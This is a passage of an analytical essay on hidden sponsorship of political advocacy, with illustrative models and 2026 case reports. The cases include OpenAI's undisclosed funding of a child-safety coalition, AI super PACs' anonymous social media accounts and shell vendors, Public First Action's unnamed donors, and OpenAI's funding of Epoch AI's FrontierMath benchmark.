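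These calculations are only illustrations, because none of the experiments measured both *d* and *c* for the same group, and the 10% is invented. The true rate is unknown because nobody can count the hidden sponsors that were never found. It probably isn't constant either, since the CIA's paper trail grew with every grant.

The model also measures only the group's standing at the end. A group exposed in its fifth year has had four years of undeserved trust. If each year's credibility counts equally and the damage never fades, total credibility under secrecy, with a 10% yearly risk of exposure and *d* at zero, falls below the total under openness only in the ninth year. A campaign to win a single vote has even less to lose from exposure, because it can close within months and a law that passes stays in force even if reporters later discover who paid for the advertisements.

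However, the calculation leaves out the sponsor's own loss of credibility when it is exposed, which was 0.52 points for the companies in Pfau's experiment. Adding this to the group's loss raises *c* to 1.12 and lowers the break-even risk to 25%.

### Costs that fall on other groups

The sponsor has no reason to count spillover, because other groups bear it. Suppose one exposure lowers the credibility of 20 honest groups by a tenth of a point each. These numbers are also invented, but Walker and Le's experiments give reason to expect some loss, since they found that revealing a front group lowers trust in advocacy groups generally. In this example, the field loses 2.6 points in total, of which the exposed group bears only 0.6. Counting the full loss lowers the break-even risk from 38% to 12%. At a 10% yearly risk, secrecy therefore stops being worthwhile for the field in the second year, three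 years earlier than for the group.

During those three years, it is rational for the sponsor to hide its role, though doing so harms everyone around it. Some of the groups harmed may be its opponents, and it may not mind harming them.

Even this calculation overstates the case for secrecy, because it counts the group's gain as a benefit. The 0.37 points are trust that audiences gave without knowing who was paying, and many would have withheld some of it if they had known. Someone judging what is good for the public rather than the campaign could reasonably leave *g* out. Hiding the sponsor would then have no benefit unless naming it would lead people to dismiss a message they ought to hear.

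### Arguments and the people who pay for them

Defenders of anonymous funding can say that this last possibility is common. An argument is sound or unsound whoever pays for it, and an audience that learns the payer's name may stop thinking about the argument. Kesselheim's team had a similar worry about their own results. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, they thought a trial's rigour, not its funding disclosure, should be a main factor in its credibility. If doctors ignore a large, well-designed trial because a company paid for it, patients may miss out on a good drug.

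Few people can check every part of an argument, so it is reasonable for them to use the source to judge the parts they cannot see. A doctor can read how a company ran a trial but cannot see the data it withheld or the failed trials it never published. The Incidental Economist argues that if such problems are more common in industry research, it is rational to trust that research less.

Suppose that a useless drug looks good in one trial out of five. A researcher who runs one trial and publishes whatever happens will mislead readers 20% of the time. A company that runs five trials and publishes only the best will have a favourable result to show 67% of the time. Even if the two published trials are identical, readers should conclude much less from the company's. So doctors may have been right to mark down strong trials as well as weak ones, since they can't tell from a good design what the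 company left out.

Policy advocacy gives sponsors the same opportunity. Readers can evaluate the economist a group quotes, but not those its funder decided not to support. Most also lack the time to do so, so they rely on shortcuts, and hiding the sponsor leaves them with a misleading one.

The objection still applies to audiences that reject an argument because of who paid for it. The Incidental Economist notes that examples of industry misconduct don't prove that industry research is more biased overall, or by how much, and that other funders have conflicts too. Three of the nine researchers on Kesselheim's team had received money from drug companies or their trade association. The reviewer mentioned this only "for irony's sake" and did not think it made the study less credible.

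People find it hard to judge how much to discount an interested source, even when they know exactly what the interest is. In another test, Cain and a colleague gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions, such as the population of the United States, that were 50% too high or too low. They told some of the students which way, up or down, the source of the answers was trying to push their guesses. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions.

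## Case reports: company money behind AI campaigns

In two 2026 campaigns, AI companies and their executives were real sponsors of the kind that experimenters had simulated. OpenAI funded a child-safety coalition without making sure that the coalition's members knew about the funding. The super PAC Leading the Future named its donors in public filings, but its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, did not have to disclose its donors, and one of its contractors ran anonymous social media accounts.

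### A ballot measure with two open sponsors

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, co-sponsored a California bill to limit children's access to AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then proposed a ballot initiative, and OpenAI responded with its own.

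On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and that OpenAI supported it. Companies would have to use age-assurance technology to identify children, and could not target them with advertising or let chatbots draw them into simulated romances. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that the partnership greatly appealed to the company.

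Critics were therefore able to attack the measure with OpenAI's name attached. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two groups that had sponsored earlier technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers about the measure. They thought that its definition of "severe harms" was too narrow to cover emotional distress, and that it would exempt AI companies from protections already in California law. John Bennett of CITED complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out the advocates it had been working with. He also pointed out that if voters passed the measure, the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote.

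Common Sense met its critics in February. The sponsors then set aside the ballot measure and took their proposals to the legislature. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely, arguing that it protected the company rather than children and limited families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

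### What the coalition left out of its emails

Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. It became the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, with OpenAI as its only funder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that the company had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. But few people would have connected the pledge with the coalition.

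The *San Francisco Standard* made that connection on 1 April. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people commonly use to get around online age checks, so he is not neutral about a law requiring those checks, but other outlets agree with him on the main facts.

In February the campaign emailed child-safety groups asking them to support a ballot measure "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in fine print on an attached flyer, where the law required it. By the time the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, its emails asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" and no longer included the fine print. The disclosure rule probably covered the ballot measure but not a list of principles, in which case the coalition no longer had to name OpenAI when it began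 recruiting public members. Its homepage and membership page did not mention the company either.

Fourteen organisations appeared on the membership page at launch. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's connection, and another first heard of it when the *Standard* called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and thought the emails "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out for himself and declined to join. He did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children", according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

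The emails also listed some California Assembly members' offices as collaborators. Those members told the *Standard* they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one office didn't know who belonged to it. So besides hiding its funder, the coalition seems to have exaggerated its support in the legislature.

"We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation," OpenAI and coalition members replied, according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. They defended the quality of the policy but did not address either point, and the members who left were complaining about the emails. As with the tobacco company's foundation, people doubted the motives more than the quality of the work.

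Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and thought it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The coalition fits the definition of a front group at least as well, because OpenAI's lawyers created it, OpenAI paid for all of it and its website didn't mention OpenAI. Its members, though, were real organisations with views of their own. The coalition needed them for their independence, which also gave them so much reason to be angry.

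Naming OpenAI would not have been enough if the coalition had misdescribed the company's role. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition to protect children. Viewers would have learned that OpenAI was involved, but they would also have understood that it was joining an existing movement of parents and teachers.

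### Whether the cause suffered

The sponsors had shelved the ballot measure before the exposure, so the exposure cannot have caused its failure. Critics had defeated it by objecting to its contents, at a time when its sponsorship was public.

OpenAI continued to campaign on child safety under its own name. On 8 April, a week after the *Standard*'s story, Golin dismissed the company's new child-safety blueprint as an attempt "to generate some good PR" in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). His distrust predated the story, as he had already refused to join the coalition. In May, OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill that Fairplay supports. Golin still thought legislators should listen to parents and advocates rather than technology companies, but he took the endorsement as a sign of "just how much momentum there now is", according to Fairplay's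 *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026).

In August, Ann O'Leary wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to support SB 1119, a state bill on young people's safety, and described the parental controls the company already offered. According to The Decoder, she had earlier defended OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics as a search for "transparency" about the critics' funding. Newsom later signed what a KQED headline called "sweeping new rules for online child safety", though it is unclear from the headline whether SB 1119 was among them.

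The cause does not seem to have been damaged. Child safety had many advocates who were independent of OpenAI, and several had publicly opposed the company before anyone exposed the coalition, so nobody could plausibly claim that OpenAI had invented the whole movement. By contrast, the Congress for Cultural Freedom had published the journals and held the conferences itself, so its critics found it easy to dismiss its arguments along with the organisation.

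Other groups did suffer slightly in the retelling. According to Wilkins' headline, OpenAI secretly funded the nonprofits' own work, but his article describes it funding the coalition that asked for their endorsement. Nothing in his article or the other accounts suggests that the members took the company's money. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought OpenAI paid the people it had misled. The coalition had also used the name of Common Sense Media, which helped to write the measure and had already annoyed its allies by negotiating alone, to attract support. No one seems to have measured whether either effect led these groups to lose members, donors or access.

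### Whether OpenAI sponsored Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Even the Campaign Legal Center, one of its harsher critics, describes the AI industry's election spending as an "open effort". Since the launch, the dispute has been over whether the $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also makes OpenAI a sponsor.

On 1 June 2026, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI denied giving anything to any super PAC, directing Leading the Future or having "visibility into their operations". It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should "not use tactics like astroturfing".

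But a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, had described the arrangement differently. He texted a reporter on 3 May that he was working for "four separate entities" and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later explained that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

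Both organisations contradicted him. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

All of these statements except Leamer's could be literally true, and his may have been imprecise rather than false. If he was thinking of Leading the Future's donors, "OpenAI" could have been shorthand for Brockman, whose money may have reached Build American AI through the super PAC. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), so the donor list that would settle the matter is private. Still, Leamer ran the operation and had no obvious reason to invent a funder. His texts are good evidence that people inside the network thought of OpenAI as a sponsor with influence, but only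 weak evidence that the company paid.

Lehane's part is better documented. He advised the network when it was being set up, and OpenAI says he is no longer involved. People in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help run it. When Transformer asked about this, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it.

The network's positions also changed along with OpenAI's. Leading the Future and Build American AI had spent $10 million on a campaign for federal law to override state AI laws. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a strong Illinois bill, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act while spending millions against the politician who had sponsored it. Andreessen Horowitz, which has given just as heavily, had long opposed state laws of this kind. Transformer describes the shift as possible evidence of OpenAI's influence. The network may also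 have shifted because it had seen these bills pass and did not want to be on the losing side.

People in Washington seem to make little distinction between Brockman and OpenAI. The newsletter Obsolete, which is highly critical of the industry, quotes AI policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely describe what "OpenAI wants" and then list Leading the Future's positions. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon objected that the super PAC and the company's own policy staff had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". If both are right, OpenAI was blamed for some views it did not hold, and its denials did not reach congressional offices.

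OpenAI's own staff were more receptive. They had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and some were relieved by the June statement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show it to congressional staff. Obsolete argues that executives put layers between the company and tactics that would upset AI researchers, because those researchers are scarce enough to have power over their employers. That is a guess about motive, but it fits the order of events. If it is right, a sponsor's own employees can be among the people it most needs to hide its role from.

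The June statement is also hard to reconcile with the child-safety coalition, which it does not mention. OpenAI wrote that many technology companies start PACs or fund existing ones to shape the public debate about AI, and that "OpenAI has not." Two months earlier, the *Standard* had reported that OpenAI's lawyers had formed a PAC and that OpenAI was its only funder. Someone who trusted the statement would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had not funded a PAC, although the company can defend its wording, since it specified employee-funded PACs and existing ones, and a committee set up for a ballot measure is not a super PAC.

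### Accounts that hid their owners

The network's clearest concealment was on social media. In spring 2026 SM4, a marketing agency acting on behalf of Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning Americans about China's progress in AI. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she wrote about the offer for *WIRED* in May. According to Transformer, the agency told her that it reported directly to Vlasto.

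The week before, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises the AI industry, had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

Johnston and Lorenz then connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that pretended to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people, posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted of trying to sabotage data centres. People associated with the super PAC had blamed similar language for attacks on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Days after OpenAI published its statement against astroturfing, Build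 American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed.

In the CIA's student programme, the sponsor knew what was happening and most members did not. Here, the organisation at the top says it did not know. That may be true of particular posts, but the vendors were working for the network, which by June had given the same explanation twice.

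The "John Doomer" account also did a kind of harm that Walker and Le's spillover experiments do not cover. A fake extremist can hurt honest groups before it is exposed, because readers who take the account for a real activist will think worse of the movement. Exposure might even repair some of that damage. Nobody has counted how many people saw the posts or believed them.

### What filings and advertisement archives add

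Leading the Future's filings identify its donors but contain little about who made its advertisements. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that the network's two main spending arms, Think Big and American Mission, had hidden the businesses they were paying. Think Big reported that 96.8% of its spending, more than $6.4 million, had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission reported that 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* notes that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the large payments began. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that they are Delaware corporations whose official addresses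 are mail centres.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, makes a similar accusation about Leading the Future's consultants. It says their fees pass through a firm called Prusik Partners.

If the allegations are correct, the super PACs broke the law by hiding whom they paid rather than who paid them, so this is not hidden sponsorship. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that established vendors may not have wanted to be seen with an unpopular client, or with one that serves both parties. It filed similar complaints against a PAC that spent on Democratic primaries and against a Texas candidate, so the practice is not limited to AI money.

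Koltai, who traced the Utah and Texas advertisements that left out AI, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI super PACs often didn't mention AI. Public First Action's super PACs used the same method as their rivals. In Texas, one advertised for a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and another for a Democrat, Colin Allred, with messages suited to each party's voters.

Committee names such as Think Big, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values give no more hint of the funders' business than the names in Pfau's front-group experiment did.

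### What the Bores race can show

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its main target. Bores made its donors a campaign issue and warned that they were trying to frighten other legislators away from regulating AI. According to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, he became a national example of an underdog facing technology money, until groups that Anthropic partly funds spent more than $10 million supporting him.

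He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, who led 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Bores's defeat does not establish that the attacks worked without a backlash, because the AI industry's money, taken together, favoured him. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which was 42% of everything they spent on the primaries. Leading the Future's attacks accounted for roughly $8 million of that, so about $13 million must have supported him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor, which is another reason for the result.

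One could equally argue that the attacks helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he became nationally known as Leading the Future's top target, and he finished a close second in a field that included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. That result is consistent with a modest backlash, but also with a capable candidate having $13 million behind him. A single race with large sums on every side can't separate these explanations, and couldn't have even if he had won.

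The race is also a poor test of hidden sponsorship because Bores himself told voters who was paying for the attacks. Naming the donors won the attacked candidate some sympathy in Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment, but that does not mean the candidate will be elected.

Overall, AI companies had got very little for their money by late June, after 35 elections, according to Fortune (2026), though Adam Kovacevich, whom it quotes, thought it too early to call any strategy a complete failure. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. The PACs may also have avoided close contests because a lobby that wants friends in both parties gains little by helping one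 of them win control of Congress.

In November, the AI super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation, but Public First had spent heavily on the other side, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally.

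### Grading the harm

The cases differ in how much their sponsors hid and in who was harmed as a result. The table lists only harm that reporters or the organisations themselves have documented.

| Case | Hidden, and from whom | The group | The sponsor | The cause | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI's funding and founding role, from partner groups and the public | Two of 14 members resigned | Critical press; Fairplay's distrust, which came earlier | None | A headline implied that members had taken OpenAI's money |
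| Build American AI's contractors | Who ran the accounts, from social media users | Public admission; one vendor dismissed | More questions to OpenAI about its ties | None | A fake activist made AI critics look violent |
| OpenAI's disputed role in Leading the Future | Possibly the company's influence, from the public and its own staff | None | Staff complaints; Congress attributed the PAC's views to OpenAI | None | None |
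| Payments through new companies | Vendors' names, from the public | A complaint to the FEC | None | None | None |
| Attacks on Bores | Nothing about the donors | Little to show for the money elsewhere | Bad publicity for both donors and industry | Leading the Future endorsed the law it had been fighting | Five Democrats faced calls to disavow its support |

The last entry refers to an April letter in which the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations urged Democratic members of Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) names five of them. The organisations objected to the PAC's ties to the Trump administration and its opposition to state laws, both of which were public.

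The coalition concealed the most, but the harm that followed was mild, at least compared with the harm to the CIA's groups. Its members had joined only weeks earlier and could leave by sending an email, whereas the student association had built its budget and its leaders' careers on the secret money. It may also be too early to count the harm, as it was for the student association after six months.

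Concealment probably worsened the staff revolt over Brockman's donations, though the revolt did not depend on it. Each discovery about Build American AI's contractors gave employees a new reason to doubt the company's claims of distance from the super PAC.

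## Case reports: AI safety groups and the accusations about their funders

AI safety groups ask companies to be more open about their models, so any secrecy about their own money makes them easy to criticize. Public First Action keeps most of its donors' names private, and the research group Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder of one of its projects only after the project had become famous. Other groups have faced accusations despite publishing their funding or denying that they had a hidden sponsor.

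### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The group's website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, yet by April 2026 the group had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs.

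Transformer, which made that calculation, contrasted Public First Action with its rival Leading the Future, which names all its donors. Public First Action had often accused Leading the Future of hiding its real aims. Leading the Future's own nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors private too, but it was not the network's main way of influencing elections.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Its spokesman said it was working to amplify public support for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, said that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". He was right, since most of the dark money in the 2024 elections took the same route. That answers the charge that the group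 did something unusual, but it does not explain why an organisation that campaigns for transparency should be content with the usual practice.

Secrecy about the other donors also affects how people see Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in an online tracker of political money, describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. The company may well be the largest donor, but it had given only a quarter of the money the group reported by the end of June. The group has not named most of its other donors, so outsiders cannot check whether "chiefly" is fair.

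### A payment that voters learned about too late

On 30 June 2026 Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI Act, won a Democratic primary for the US House. Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos, had spent $1 million on advertisements for him and $1 million on advertisements against his opponent, Shannon Bird. The next day Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given the fund $2 million. The fund did not have to report the gift until later in July. The fund's online advertisements seem to have focused on immigration, drug prices and voting rights, so voters could not have guessed from them that an AI group was involved.

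Public First Action confirmed the gift but said that it had not paid for any particular advertisement, that the fund had decided which ones to run, and that it expected the fund to report the money on time. The fund had endorsed Rutinel the previous October, so its support for him did not depend on the gift. But the fund received $2 million and spent $2 million on the race. Matching sums exposed the CIA's conduits in the 1960s, and here they suggest that both sides knew what the money was for, whoever chose the advertisements.

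Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center who did not know which groups were involved, compared the tactic to creating a committee just before an election so that its first donor report comes after the vote. She also said that a group like Latino Victory Fund may be better at turning out voters. The district's population is 40% Latino. Public First Action may also have avoided spending openly because the Democrats' main House super PAC, which expected a close race in November, had discouraged the largest AI groups from spending in it.

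The group had shown it could do this openly when it backed Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress earlier in the year through another PAC, and the public knew about it well before election day. In Colorado, the secrecy only had to last a few weeks to keep the information from everyone who voted.

### The maths test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, does not lobby or recommend policies, so OpenAI's payment to it was not strictly hidden sponsorship of advocacy. But Epoch's work is useful only if people trust it, and Epoch withheld OpenAI's name from the people who did the work.

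In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems left unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Earlier models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

The rest came out on 18 January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Most thought only Epoch would have the answers. Epoch had not systematically told them about OpenAI's involvement, even after the December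 announcement.

Epoch itself disclosed the sponsor, though late, while the contractor revealed the terms of the sponsorship. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the test's 300 core problems, and it could see most of the solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments under the contractor's post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch kept back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

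Parts of this apology needed correcting. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that the set was still being developed. A few days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that the set would contain 50 problems, and that OpenAI would own them and see the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. OpenAI's terms explain why Epoch didn't name the company, but not why it told many contributors nothing about the funding.

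One reader of the post wrote that he did not mind Epoch taking OpenAI's money or OpenAI having the solutions, but added, "What does bother me is Epoch concealing this information." Others objected to OpenAI having access to the problems. Some contributors had probably hoped that the test would warn the world about dangerous abilities, but a company that holds the problems can use them to build those abilities faster, by running them on dozens of small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. If Epoch alone had held the problems, OpenAI would have learned only how its finished models scored.

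Epoch is an unusually clear case of harm from concealment because mathematicians who would have refused to help an AI company helped one without knowing it. Apologizing later could not restore their choice.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. Its *Funders* page now lists grants of $70,000 or more with their dates, along with most of its contracts with companies, including several with OpenAI. Epoch also says there that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

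### Grants that were public but little noticed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on technology policy, including AI, in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a funder preoccupied with AI catastrophe was helping decide which dangers lawmakers heard about, at the expense of harms that were already happening. They also noted Open Philanthropy's connections to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit if rules designed around extreme risks were too expensive for smaller rivals.

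Open Philanthropy's best defence was that it had listed its grants to Horizon on its own website before Politico drew attention to them. People can still feel deceived when they learn something that was already public. In the British survey about the tobacco-funded foundation, trust fell when respondents learned about funding that the foundation had already disclosed.

The defence also does not address the critics' main objection, which is to the funder's influence. Publishing the grants does not reduce that influence. An office that accepts a free adviser may know who is paying and still get advice that reflects the funder's priorities.

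### Subpoenas in search of a hidden sponsor

OpenAI accused some of its critics of hiding their sponsors. In 2025, several small groups that had opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company received subpoenas and complaints from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups included Encode, which works on AI governance, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

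Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in its competitors. She accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on the question. If a rival company had been paying them, the courts and the public would have had good reason to care. The question was reasonable, even though OpenAI's own child-safety coalition began leaving the company's name out of emails some months later.

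The evidence The Decoder describes is thin. OpenAI suspected a link to Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the firm explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The groups denied ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called the suggestion "false and a distraction", and her colleague Nathan Calvin thought OpenAI struggled to believe that people simply cared about the issue.

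A small group has to spend time and money answering a subpoena even if the suspicion is baseless. The accusation can also do damage without proof, because legislators who hear it may wonder whether it is true.

### When an accusation pays

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2016) worked out when a company can gain by casting doubt on an advocacy group. Lyon is the professor who later thought that OpenAI's child-safety coalition met the definition of astroturfing.

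Their model has a policymaker, an advocacy group and a company. The policymaker has to decide whether to regulate a problem that may be serious or mild, and passing any law takes time and effort. The group knows how serious the problem is and wants somewhat stricter rules than the policymaker does. The company wants the weakest rules it can get.

Lobbying is costly, so a "moderate" group lobbies only when the problem is serious. A policymaker who sees a moderate group lobbying can therefore conclude that the problem is serious. A "radical" group wants strict rules so much that it lobbies whether or not the problem is serious, so its lobbying is uninformative. The policymaker does not know whether the group is moderate or radical.

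Let *h* be the chance that the problem is serious, before anyone lobbies, and *r* the chance that the group is radical. The group will lobby if the problem is serious, or if the problem is mild and the group is radical. When it lobbies, the policymaker should therefore put the chance that the problem is serious at

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*)

Suppose *h* is 30% and *r* is 10%. Lobbying then raises the policymaker's belief that the problem is serious from 30% to 81%.

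The company can't change this just by calling the group radical, because it would say that about any group that wanted to regulate it. But it can pay for an investigation and promise to publish the result. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's example, the policymaker starts with a 10% suspicion that the group is radical. The investigation correctly identifies every radical group but also labels half of all moderate groups radical. It will therefore call the group radical 55% of the time: in the 10% of cases where the group is radical, and in half of the other 90%. A policymaker who knows this will raise the suspicion only to 10/55, or 18%, after that verdict.

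Even a suspicion of 18% can stop a policymaker from acting on a serious problem. At that level, lobbying leaves the policymaker only 70% sure that the problem is serious, which is too low if a law is worth the effort only at 75% or more. The policymaker would have acted on every serious problem without the investigation, but now acts only when the verdict is "moderate" and leaves 55% of serious problems alone.

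The company does even better with a less careful investigation. A suspicion of just over 14% is enough to bring the policymaker's belief below 75%. An investigation could raise that much suspicion while wrongly labelling almost two-thirds of moderate groups, leaving nearly 70% of serious problems unregulated. The company's best strategy is to discredit the group as often as it can, but only enough to stop the law.

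The tactic doesn't always help the company. An investigation can't prevent a law if the policymaker would regulate even a mild problem, and it is unnecessary if the policymaker already distrusts the group too much to act.

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon assume that the policymaker knows exactly how biased the investigation is. Legislators often don't, and may become more suspicious than they should, as one of the paper's examples suggests. In 1996 an article in the *Wall Street Journal* falsely accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of changing an international report to deceive policymakers. Santer and 40 colleagues wrote a reply, but the newspaper removed the colleagues' names, so he appeared to be defending himself alone.

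OpenAI's subpoenas differ from the investigation in the model because OpenAI did not have to publish what it found. People who understood this would treat the company's continued silence as mild evidence in the groups' favour, but few people keep track of accusations that nobody has followed up.

### What secrecy adds to suspicion

The model describes biased groups, but it can be extended to groups with hidden sponsors. A group secretly paid by a competitor of OpenAI would attack OpenAI whether or not its complaint was sound, so it would behave like a radical group. The starting suspicion would then depend partly on how much the group has revealed about its funding. The table compares groups that begin with different levels of suspicion, keeping the investigation and the 30% chance of a serious problem the same.

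| Suspicion before the investigation | Suspicion after an adverse verdict | Belief that the problem is serious, before | Belief that the problem is serious, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 4% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 70% |
| 30% | 46% | 59% | 48% |

If a policymaker needs to be 75% sure that a group is trustworthy, the group can still persuade them after the accusation if their initial doubt was 2%, but not if it was 10%. If their initial doubt was 30%, the group was already unpersuasive before the accusation.

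A group's denial is weak evidence, as is the company's bare accusation, because both could be expected whether or not the group had a secret sponsor. An accused group needs evidence that a front group could not easily produce, such as audited accounts, and this is easier to provide if the group was already publishing its funding when it was accused. A donor list that the group writes itself is weaker evidence, since a front group would leave out its secret sponsor.

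### What openness leaves unanswered

Even complete accounts show only who paid, not what the donors want or whether the group would disagree with them. Anthropic announced both of its gifts to Public First Action, and people have still argued about what they mean.

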